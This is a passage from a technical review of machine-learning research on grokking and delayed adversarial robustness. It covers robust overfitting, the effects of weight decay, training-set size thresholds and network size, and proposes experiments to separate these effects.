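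These networks trained far beyond interpolation and were still fragile, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep networks always become robust eventually. A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that Vardi and colleagues measured the perturbation after training had finished, so the networks might have been even more fragile earlier, and that random labels give a network no general pattern to find. Lyu and Li sped up training in a similar way on MNIST, and their network did become more robust.

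The other reply is that a network can be "non-robust" in the sense of these theorems and still be fairly robust by the standards of the experiments. With ten clusters, the critical radius of 1/√K is 32% of the length of a cluster centre. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.03 on an image whose pixels have a typical size of 0.5 changes the image by at most 6% of its length. A network could therefore fail in the theorems' sense and still withstand every attack of that size. If the data had more than about 280 clusters, the critical radius would fall below 6%. Nobody knows how many such clusters the photographs in CIFAR-10 form, or whether they form clusters of this kind.

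The theorems also limit how robust a network can be at the end of training, but they don't describe how its robustness changes before then. A late rise from a very low level to that limit would be consistent with them. They conflict more directly with the claim that margins alone explain such a rise, since they show that a larger normalised margin doesn't always make a network more robust.

### Robust overfitting

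Adversarial training gives the network every incentive to become robust, and there too longer training can do harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout. They lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first reduction, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it occurred on all four image collections that they tested:

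| Data | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best values are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best point in training. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance variation is around half a percentage point, and choosing this way can't explain a fall of eight points.

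The learning-rate schedule affects the shape of the curve but isn't the whole cause of the decline. Schedules that lowered the rate more smoothly gave smoother curves with lower peaks, but the curves still declined. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent the decline either. The decline also isn't limited to PGD training. With TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction.

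The simplest remedy was to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues did this with ordinary PGD training, they reached 56.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 56.6% published for TRADES, which had looked like a clear improvement over PGD training. They also tried penalties on the weights, including weight decay, and data augmentation that masks part of each image or blends pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes made the network more robust, but the result varied widely from one epoch to the next.

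### Are the two findings compatible?

Delayed robustness and robust overfitting are opposite changes in the same measurement, but they arise from different training:

| | Delayed robustness | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Unperturbed | Attacked afresh for each batch |
| Loss | At the image itself | At the worst point the attack finds nearby |
| Radius during training | None | 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm |
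| Radius when tested on photographs | 0.0025 to 0.20 | The same as in training |
| Late change in robust accuracy | Rises from a low level | Falls from a peak |

The test radius was almost the same as the smallest one in Humayun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, so it doesn't explain the difference, but the loss might. An adversarially trained network can keep lowering its loss by fitting the attacked versions of its training images, and what it learns from them may not carry over to attacked test images. In ordinary training, attacked images never enter the loss, so the network can't overfit to them in this way. Any robustness it gains is a side effect of something else, such as a growing margin, so both findings can be true.

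Batch normalisation may be another difference. In some of their experiments, Rice and colleagues trained wide ResNets, which normally include it. If it suppresses late robustness in ordinary training, it might also prevent a gain that would otherwise offset part of the decline.

Robust overfitting shows that more training does not always make networks more robust. It also raises the question of whether a side effect of training can be specific to the training images. In Humayun and colleagues' MNIST networks, the learned function late in training was simpler around training images than around test images, as measured by local complexity. In their CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, local complexity was almost the same around both sets of images throughout training.

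Attacking both the training and test images during a long ordinary run would show whether ordinary training has its own form of robust overfitting. The most useful network to test is the CIFAR-10 network of Walker and colleagues, which lost robustness during ordinary training. Robust overfitting would appear as rising accuracy on attacked training images and falling accuracy on attacked test images. If both accuracies fell, the loss of robustness would have to have another cause.

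## The effect of weight decay

The CIFAR-10 network that lost robustness in Walker and colleagues' experiment was trained with a weight decay of 0.001. Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay for the CIFAR-10 networks in which they saw late robustness. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the different outcomes to weight decay. Still, the contrast is unexpected, because weight decay usually helps delayed generalisation, and it raises the possibility that delayed generalisation and delayed robustness depend on weight decay differently.

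### Two kinds of weight decay

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, one optimisation step is

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L

The term λθ is the gradient of the L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖². Adding this penalty to the loss therefore has the same effect as multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. If the loss gradient were zero, the weights would fall to 37% of their size in 1/(ηλ) steps. This decay time is a useful unit for comparing experiments. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1, it is 1,000 steps.

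Adam breaks the equivalence because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides λθ along with everything else. AdamW, a variant of Adam, keeps the shrinkage separate, or "decoupled", so all weights shrink by the same proportion. If A stands for Adam's averaging and rescaling, the two rules are:

- Adam with an L2 penalty: θ ← θ − η · A(∇L + λθ)
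- AdamW: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · A(∇L)

Take a weight of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, and suppose that the loss gradient fluctuates around zero. The weight then shrinks per step by roughly these amounts:

| Typical size of the loss gradient | Adam with an L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

Loss gradients become small once a network has fitted its training data. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the weights in this example then shrink up to 200 times faster for the same λ, just when grokking might occur. A decay of 0.01 can therefore be weak or strong, depending on the optimiser and the learning rate.

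### The weight-norm account

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributed delayed generalisation to the weight norm. Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) summarises their explanation as a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, with loss close to zero at any sufficiently large norm, while the test loss curve is U-shaped, with low loss only in an intermediate range. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training data quickly but generalises only after weight decay has slowly reduced the norm to that range.

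This explains why the delay can be so long. If the weights start at eight times the right size and decay acts alone, they take ln 8, or about 2.1, time constants to shrink to that size. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decoupled weight decay of 0.01, that is about 208,000 steps.

The norm can't be the whole explanation, though. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without biases divides all the scores by the same number, so the network's predictions and test accuracy stay the same. Weight decay can improve accuracy only in combination with the loss gradient, which counteracts the shrinkage and so favours weights that fit the data with a smaller norm.

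*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* looked for a critical weight norm in six networks trained on addition modulo 97. The five networks with 512 neurons per layer generalised when their root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This gives some support for a threshold, but each setting was run only once. All the networks also generalised near the bottom of the norm's decline, where it changes slowly, so the values would probably be similar even without a threshold. The sixth network, which was narrower, generalised at 0.070.

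### Sweeps on modular arithmetic

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and three runs at each weight decay value. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%. Accuracy on multiplication reached 90% at almost the same step.

| Weight decay | Step | Decay times |
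|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | Not reached | – |

For weight decay of 0.5 or less, the waiting time before generalisation is almost inversely proportional to the weight decay. Generalisation took between eight and ten decay times, so the speed at which the weights shrink seems to determine how long generalisation takes.

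Xu concludes that weight decay is essential because the runs without it failed to generalise, but those runs lasted only 50,000 to 250,000 steps. If the pattern continued, even a decay of 0.01 would require about a million steps. With a third task added, one run at a decay of 0.1 needed 232,400 steps to generalise on all three. The failures at zero decay therefore don't show whether the networks would never generalise or would only do so very late. The best-known run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay and did generalise, after close to a million steps.

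*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also varied weight decay for two networks, with three runs per value and a limit of 400,000 steps. The four-layer fully connected network used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.03, and the one-layer transformer used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. The decay times below for SGD account for momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps and here makes the weights shrink about ten times faster.

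| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps | Decay times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 6.8 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 7.6 |
| | 0.002 or 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | – | – |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
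| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 18 |
| | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44 |
| | 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 131 |
| | 5.0 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120 |

The fully connected network follows the same inverse rule as Xu's transformer. At a decay of 0.00001, the rule predicts a delay of about two million steps, far beyond the limit, so the failure to grok there is expected. The networks with a decay of 0.002 or more failed because they never fitted their training data. The four-layer networks in the paper's earlier comparison of depths also used a decay of 0.002 and never fitted their data, so their failure to grok may have been due more to the decay than to the depth.

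The shortest delays occurred at a weight decay of 0.001 for the fully connected network and 5.0 for the transformer, a 5,000-fold difference that the paper emphasizes. The difference is much smaller in decay times, which are about 3,300 steps for the fully connected network and 200 for the transformer, a factor of 17. The transformer's optimum is also uncertain, because 5.0 was the highest value tested. With five runs at 5.0 instead of three, the average delay rose to 50,800 steps, longer than the three-run average at 0.5. If 0.5 is the real optimum, the transformer's decay time is 2,000 steps, fairly close to that of the fully connected network.

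Ootani measured how often a transformer with only 11,856 parameters generalises when trained with AdamW on 80 of the 100 possible sums modulo 10. A run counted as a success if accuracy on the other 20 sums ever reached 70%.

| Weight decay | Success rate | Mean best accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Ootani reports ten runs per value, which can't produce a rate of 27%. The figure does match another experiment in the paper, where 81 of 300 runs succeeded at the same decay. In any case, the difference between 20% and 27% is well within chance variation. At the learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 0.01 has a decay time of 33,000 steps. The runs lasted no more than about 7,500 steps, so the weight decay had little time to take effect.

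The accuracy of 2% at a decay of 1.0 is below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that always gave the most common answer in its training set would score this badly, because each answer belongs to exactly ten of the 100 sums, so the most common answer in training is the least common among the unseen sums. The decay probably prevented the network from learning the task at all. In these runs, accuracy on unseen sums rose soon after training accuracy, with little of the long delay that defines grokking. The runs show that decay affects whether such a network generalises, but they are weak evidence about the delay.

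Increasing an already high weight decay has different effects in different experiments. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report that doubling the decay from 1 to 2 in a two-layer transformer brought generalisation forward from step 3,398 to step 1,528 on average. In the one-layer transformer above, the same change lengthened the average delay, although the runs varied widely. Wang and colleagues trained on 40% of the table, compared with 20% for the one-layer transformer, which may have made their networks more tolerant of strong decay.

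### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a transition from "lazy" to "rich" training, which helps explain why weight decay speeds up generalisation without being strictly necessary. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In rich training, the features change.

Large initial weights favour lazy training. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, ab, and must rise by 1. If both weights start at 100, each needs to grow by only 0.005%, compared with 41% if both start at 1. The network with large weights can therefore fit its data almost without changing its features, but what it learns that way may not generalise.

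Weight decay can end the lazy phase by pulling the weights away from their initial values, but the phase can also end without it. Under cross-entropy loss, the weights keep growing after interpolation and eventually move far enough for the features to change, though this can take a very long time.

In practice, rounding errors may stop the process before it finishes. Ootani summarises work by Prieto and colleagues (2025), who found that training without regularisation on grokking tasks can cause a numerical failure they call softmax collapse. Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. In this failure, the same rounding that weakens PGD removes the part of the training gradient that would raise the correct score further, so the network stops improving before it has generalised. Prieto and colleagues fixed this with a numerically more stable function.

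Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough for the computer to calculate a useful gradient. Softmax collapse could also have contributed to the failures of Xu's networks at zero decay, since those networks used cross-entropy. Repeating the experiments in 64-bit arithmetic, which can handle larger score gaps, would help show whether the networks needed decay or failed for numerical reasons.

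### Late robustness without weight decay

Humayun and colleagues used zero weight decay in all their main experiments on photographs and text, so if the robustness in any of them is real, delayed robustness doesn't require decay. Their PGD results alone don't establish that it is real, because growing score gaps may have weakened the attack. Fahradyan and colleagues provide better evidence. They also used zero decay for their ResNet18, vision transformers and small GPT, and still found a late rise in robustness under AutoAttack. That evidence covers only small radii on photographs, but it shows that some late robustness appears without decay.

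Growing margins could explain why robustness appears late even without weight decay, since training with cross-entropy can still raise the normalised margin. Softmax collapse can't have stopped training completely in these networks, because their robustness and local complexity were still changing late in the run.

Late robustness could depend on weight decay in the fully connected MNIST networks, even though it doesn't in the others. Both groups trained these networks with a decay of 0.01, and Fahradyan and colleagues used squared error, following the original experiments. Squared error can reach zero. Once it does, the loss no longer pushes the weights, and they move mainly because of decay.

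The effect of weight decay depends on whether it is decoupled or applied as an L2 penalty. Robust accuracy in the original MNIST network began to rise at about step 10,000. By then, at the learning rate of 0.001 that Fahradyan and colleagues used for their own MNIST network, decoupled decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the weights by less than 10% if nothing opposed it. That seems too little to cause a large change. An L2 penalty under Adam could have had a much larger effect, since it can shrink a weight by almost the full learning rate at every step once the loss gradient is small. Humayun and colleagues used Adam but don't specify which form of decay they applied. The standard version of Adam in the widely used PyTorch library applies weight decay as an L2 penalty.

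### Conflicting accounts of stronger decay

Humayun and colleagues describe the effect of increasing the decay in several places, and the descriptions don't agree:

| Place in the paper | Network | Effect of stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table | Fully connected, MNIST | Delays adversarial grokking |
| Main text | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Delays or hastens region migration, depending on the amount |
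| Appendix | Convolutional | Delays or removes the second descent in local complexity |
| Figure caption | Fully connected, MNIST | None stated |

All of these concern the same figure, so at least one description of the network must be wrong. The figure also plots local complexity, not robust accuracy, so the entry in the summary table is inferred from region boundaries, although its column heading refers to adversarial grokking.

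The statements about timing might be compatible if a little weight decay hastens migration and a lot delays it. The summary table covers an increase from 0 to 1, which is very large for a network that normally trains at 0.01, and the table may describe only the effect at the upper end of that range. It is still unclear which network the experiment used.

The missing second descent is also ambiguous. According to the appendix, strong decay lowers the peak of local complexity during the ascent. Suppose that without decay the number of boundaries near the data climbs to 40 and then falls to 10, while with strong decay it climbs only to 12 and stays there. The second network shows no region migration, yet it ends with almost as few boundaries near the data as the first. Its robustness might even appear earlier, because the boundaries never crowded around the data.

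Fahradyan and colleagues write that weight decay speeds up delayed generalisation but postpones the rise and fall of local complexity in delayed robustness. This summary is simpler than the original supports, because it omits the main text's remark that decay can also hasten migration. They chose their decay values to match those of Humayun and colleagues, so their experiments don't test the claim.

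### Robust accuracy at different decay values

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured robust accuracy directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using SGD, with L2 penalties from 0.000001 to 0.01. They then attacked 1,000 test images at a radius of 8/255, using two methods that don't need the network's gradients. One was Square Attack with 500 queries per image, a tenth of what standard AutoAttack uses. The other was a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on substitute networks and applies them to the target.

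Weight decay had opposite effects on robust accuracy under the two attacks. Under Square Attack, robust accuracy generally rose with decay. The effect was small in ensembles that trained on the full dataset, where accuracy fluctuated between 36% and 42% up to a decay of 0.008. In ensembles whose members trained on separate parts of the data, it ranged from 32% to 46%. Under the transfer attack, robust accuracy was higher with less decay, reaching about 27% in the full-data ensembles and 65% in the split-data ensembles, where clean accuracy was then only 77%.

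The gain under the transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness. The substitute networks were trained with the default decay of 0.0005, so a network trained with much less decay may have different weak points. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain to the networks being less smooth, since perturbations designed for a smooth substitute often fail on them. They expect smoother networks to do better under Square Attack, and cite earlier work linking the product ηλ to an implicit penalty on the Jacobian. On that view, weight decay should make a network more robust, whereas Humayun and colleagues' summary table suggests that it delays robustness.

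Both could be true, because a network can become robust later and still end up more robust. Zimmer and Karame attacked only finished networks, so their results can't show when robustness appeared. They trained for up to 200 passes through the data, or about 62,500 steps if a single network trained on all the data not held out for validation. That would be long enough to include the late rise in robustness in Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18, which began after about 10,000 steps. However, a standard ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which suppresses that rise, and Zimmer and Karame also used early stopping.

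### A decisive experiment

To settle the question, a sweep would have to measure robust accuracy throughout training in the same network, at zero decay and at several positive values. It should use AdamW, or at least state the form of decay and the learning rate. Running the MNIST network with both squared error and cross-entropy would show whether decay matters only when the loss can reach zero. The runs should also be long. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, 200,000 steps are only two decay times, while generalisation in Xu's two-task experiment took eight or more on average.

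The result of a weight decay sweep could depend on the choice of attack. Less decay allows larger score gaps, so in a sweep that relied on PGD with cross-entropy, networks without decay might appear to become robust first, even if decay had no effect on their true robustness. Using standard AutoAttack at several radii would largely avoid this problem.

Strong weight decay can lower robust accuracy by preventing a network from learning. Experimenters should therefore report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, and measure how long robustness takes to appear after test accuracy levels off.

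Each weight decay value would need many runs, because three could easily hide a real difference or suggest a false one. Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, changed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs of a grokking experiment. The total number of successful runs was similar, at 74 with one thread and 81 with four.

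Even a careful sweep would mix two effects, because decay influences both how a network first fits its data and what happens afterwards. To separate them, experimenters could train one network without decay until its test accuracy levels off, then continue from that checkpoint at several decay values. All the continuations would start with the same clean accuracy, margins and region boundaries, so any difference in when robust accuracy rose would have to come from the decay applied after generalisation.

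## The effect of training-set size, network size and batch size

Training-set size, like weight decay, can change the time to delayed generalisation by a large factor, and a network trained on too little data may never generalise. Humayun and colleagues report that delayed robustness also appears earlier with more data, a wider or deeper network, or larger batches. These results are hard to interpret because each change also alters how often the network trains on each image, how fast it fits its training data, or both.

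### How much data generalisation needs

Power and colleagues measured the effect of data most closely on a table of permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the table lists the result of following each rearrangement with each other or itself, giving 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. When the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, reducing it by one percentage point of the table raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table would need five to eight times as many steps as one trained on 30%. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell as the set shrank, which further lengthened the delay between fitting the training set and reaching 99% validation accuracy.

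Varma and colleagues derive a minimum training-set size from their theory that training with weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller weights. A network that memorises needs larger weights to store each added training example, while a network that has learned the rule already predicts the example correctly and can keep its weights the same.

Suppose that memorising takes one weight of size 1 per example, and that the rule takes a weight norm of 40 however many examples there are. Memorising n examples then takes a norm of √n, which is smaller than the rule's norm below 1,600 examples and larger above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

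They tested the idea on addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random labels. The norm these networks needed for a given score grew with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the rule, the norm needed stayed the same.

They also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on the whole table and then continued on only part of it. If that part was too small, accuracy on the sums left out fell from 100% to nearly zero. The network was given no new examples that could overwrite what it had learned, so the drop must have come from the smaller training set. The size below which accuracy fell was also the same for different strengths of weight decay. This fits the theory, in which weight decay affects how fast the network moves to the more efficient solution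 but not which solution is more efficient.

### Recent tests of the threshold

The smallest training set that appears to allow grokking may depend on how long the networks are trained. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) found no delayed generalisation on modular addition and subtraction with 25% or less of the table, even after 30,000 iterations in a test at 20%. They treat 25% as the point below which generalisation is impossible. But Varma and colleagues had already trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, or 12% to 16% of the table. Many of these networks generalised fully, some after staying at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. At least six of the 200 ended at middling accuracy.

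Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalise with less training data than their threshold. They trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalised with only 20% of its table. A network of this size can therefore learn the rule from that few equations with extra guidance, and the threshold applies only to training on the equations alone.

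The minimum training-set size also depends on the task. Ootani trained a very small transformer on (a·b + c·d) modulo M, where the four inputs are digits and there are 10,000 possible questions. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalised for M = 8, but only four of ten did for M = 10. With 3,000 examples, all runs generalised for both values of M. On a simpler task with 1,000 possible questions, only three of ten runs generalised for M = 10 with 600 examples. Similar success rates required 20% of the possible questions on the first task and 60% on the second, so neither the number of examples nor their share of the possible questions determines the minimum alone.

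Ootani's threshold may be partly due to differences in the amount of training. He allowed each run up to 1,500 passes through its training set in batches of 16, so a run with 4,000 examples could take five times as many optimisation steps as one with 800.

*Grokking Explained* (2025) links late generalisation to differences between the training and test distributions rather than to dataset size. In its experiments, too, smaller datasets made the effect stronger, but it still appeared in larger ones.

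### True labels and random labels

Humayun and colleagues trained their four-layer MNIST network on sets ranging from 1,000 images to the full 60,000. With more images, robust accuracy rose earlier at every radius they tested, and region migration also began earlier.

When Humayun and colleagues repeated the sweep with random labels, they found the opposite effect. More images delayed region migration, mainly by prolonging the ascent, the phase in which neuron boundaries crowd around the data. The number of boundaries around random points in the input space changed less. The researchers conclude that a network with more to memorise takes longer to complete the ascent.

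The contrast makes sense if extra images help only when their labels follow a shared rule. With true labels, a function that fits a thousand sevens will probably fit the next one. If the labels are random, two nearly identical sevens may have different labels, so the network has to place a boundary between them. Such boundaries can't move far from the data without changing the answers the network has memorised.

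The largest random-label set may also have been close to the most that this network could store. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated that small transformers can memorise about 0.785 bits per parameter. Each random label, one of ten digits, takes 3.32 bits to store, so 60,000 labels take about 199,000 bits. At the estimated rate, a network with four layers of 200 neurons, which has about 280,000 parameters, could store about 219,000 bits. The rate may differ for a fully connected network, but region migration may have been delayed partly because the data were still hard for the network to fit.

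Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, studied rule learning and memorisation in the same network. They trained small transformers to produce the table of scores that a standard algorithm computes when aligning two short DNA sequences. They gave each table four extra random bits, which the network could only memorise. With few examples, the network learned the tables and the random bits at about the same time and did badly on new sequences. With many examples, it learned the tables well before the random bits, although the tables were much longer. Memorising the bits took more steps as the dataset grew.

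Networks did not always learn the rule faster with more data. Without the random bits, they generalised in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size and needed more steps with the largest sets. On three-digit multiplication, the number of steps levelled off as the dataset grew.

So and colleagues suggest that small samples contain accidental patterns that help a network start learning. They tested this on Rule 90, a simple program in which each new cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Over all possible inputs, neither neighbour alone predicts the new cell. But in 100 random examples, the share of ones typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, compared with half a point in 10,000 examples. Deliberately adding such biases to the training data made the networks generalise faster on unbiased test data. Adding examples can therefore slow learning even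 though it gives the network more information about the rule, and Humayun and colleagues' MNIST result may not hold for every task.

### Steps and passes

"Earlier" can mean after fewer optimisation steps or after fewer passes through the data, and the two can differ enormously:

| Training set | Batch size | Steps per pass | Passes in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST images | 200 | 5 | 20,000 |
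| 60,000 MNIST images | 200 | 300 | 333 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 64 | 781 | 128 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 512 | 98 | 1,024 |

For MNIST with true labels, more data made robustness appear earlier, whether training is measured in steps or in passes through the training set. With 1,000 images, robust accuracy began to rise at about step 10,000, after 2,000 passes. With 60,000 images, it began to rise before step 10,000, which is within 33 passes if the larger runs also used batches of 200. In that case, the rise came at least 60 times earlier in passes.

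With random labels, whether more data delays region migration could depend on whether time is measured in training steps or in passes through the data. If migration began at step 10,000 with 1,000 images and at step 100,000 with 60,000, it would come ten times later in steps but six times earlier in passes. Humayun and colleagues' claim of a delay holds in both units only if the number of steps grew more than 60-fold. The slowdown that So and colleagues found could also depend on the unit. They counted steps, and if doubling the data less than doubled the number of steps, the networks with more data generalised after fewer passes.

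Whether to measure training in steps or in passes through the data depends on the question. Steps are more relevant to processes that act at every update, such as weight decay, while passes measure how many chances the network has had to memorise each example. The total number of images processed matters most when deciding whether longer training is worth the extra compute.

The delay also depends on when the network interpolates its training data. A network usually needs more steps to fit a larger training set, so the delay between interpolation and robustness can shrink even if robustness appears no earlier.

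### An earlier rise or a higher one

More data might speed up the process that makes a network robust, or it might make the network more robust in the end. Both can make robust accuracy rise earlier at a fixed radius. Suppose that the smallest successful perturbation grows quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 63% of its final value after a time τ. A network trained on little data has a final value of 0.05 and a τ of 20,000 steps. More data might shorten τ to 7,800 steps or raise the final value to 0.10:

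| Network | Step at which it withstands 0.03 | Step at which it withstands 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 18,300 | Never |
| More data, faster process | 7,100 | Never |
| More data, higher final value | 7,100 | 18,300 |

At a radius of 0.03, the two kinds of improvement look identical. We can distinguish them at a larger radius if the network trained on little data never becomes robust there. Humayun and colleagues tested several radii but describe only when robustness rises, not its final level.

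Clean accuracy also complicates the comparison. A network trained on 60,000 MNIST images classifies more test images correctly than one trained on 1,000, so it has more images on which it could be robust. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy at each step would remove most of this advantage.

There is a good reason to expect a higher final level. Suppose that an input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to 0.2 times the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. These coordinates are stronger versions of the weak features in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. By the flip-distance formula, its robustness depends on the number of examples as follows:

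| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Typical gap | ℓ1 norm of the weights | Typical flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.9% | 400 | 8,140 | 0.05 |
| 25 | Above 99.9% | 400 | 2,330 | 0.17 |
| 100 | Above 99.9% | 400 | 2,020 | 0.20 |

A classifier trained on one example has almost perfect clean accuracy, because the noise in the example's 10,000 coordinates mostly cancels when the classifier adds them up. But an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight at once, which makes this classifier four times as fragile as one that averages 100 examples. Using more than 100 examples hardly helps, since a perturbation of 0.2 per coordinate erases the difference between the classes. The gain in robustness here comes entirely from more data, not longer training.

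A deep network doesn't simply average its examples, but the calculation shows how a dataset could be large enough for accuracy and too small for robustness. That might explain why the CIFAR-10 network of Walker and colleagues lost robustness when it trained on only 1,024 images. One could test this with a version of the ungrokking experiment, in which a network that has become robust on all 50,000 images continues training on 1,024 of them. If robustness has its own critical dataset size, and 1,024 images are too few, robust accuracy should fall more than clean accuracy.

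### Wider and deeper networks

Humayun and colleagues' summary table lists every increase in network size as bringing delayed robustness forward:

| Network and data | Change | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Local complexity |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Local complexity and clean accuracy |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Width from 16 to 64 filters | Table entry only |
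| GPT, Shakespeare text | Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Table entry only |

Region migration came earlier in the MNIST networks, and the paper infers the effect on robustness from it. The appendix says these networks ranged in depth from 2 to 5. In the shallowest, the late fall in local complexity appeared only when the researchers measured larger neighbourhoods, so some boundaries stayed very close to the training images.

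As width grew from 20 to 1,000 neurons per layer, the ascent began earlier and local complexity reached a higher peak. The higher peak is to be expected, since each neuron adds a boundary. With 2,000 neurons, however, the peak around the training images was lower. Humayun and colleagues suggest that very wide networks regularise themselves by placing fewer boundaries around the data.

The earlier timing may simply be because wider networks learn faster, in effect, at the same learning rate, so everything in their training happens sooner. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If all the changes push a neuron's weighted sum in the same direction, one step can change that sum 100 times as much with 2,000 inputs as with 20 inputs of similar size. Repeating the sweep with a learning rate adjusted to each width would show whether size itself matters.

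### How large a network must be to grok

A larger network can generalise earlier and still show a longer delay. Song and Ye showed this with two-layer transformers trained on half of the table for division modulo a prime. They measured how many passes through the training data each network needed to generalise, and how many the same network needed to memorise an equal number of random answers.

A network large enough to store its training answers does not necessarily memorise them first. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 equations, and storing their answers takes about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. Networks somewhat above the required size still generalised without delay, because learning the rule was quicker than memorising the answers.

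In Song and Ye's fitted formulas, doubling the number of parameters makes generalisation about 2.2 times faster. The effect on memorisation depends on how much of the network's capacity the random answers fill. If doubling reduces that share from 40% to 20%, memorisation becomes about 22 times faster. Beyond a certain network size, memorisation therefore becomes faster than generalisation, and the delay appears.

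Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which all ten runs began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The predicted size was typically about 48% too large. The formulas also predicted that no network of any size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168, where the training sets are larger and take longer to memorise. Some networks still showed a consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

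These results concern delayed generalisation, but they show a gap in the summary table of Humayun and colleagues, which does not give both the interpolation time and the robustness time for each network. If a wider network interpolates ten times sooner but becomes robust only twice as soon, it becomes robust earlier, but the ratio of its robustness time to its interpolation time is five times larger. A robustness sweep should therefore report both times.

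### Larger batches

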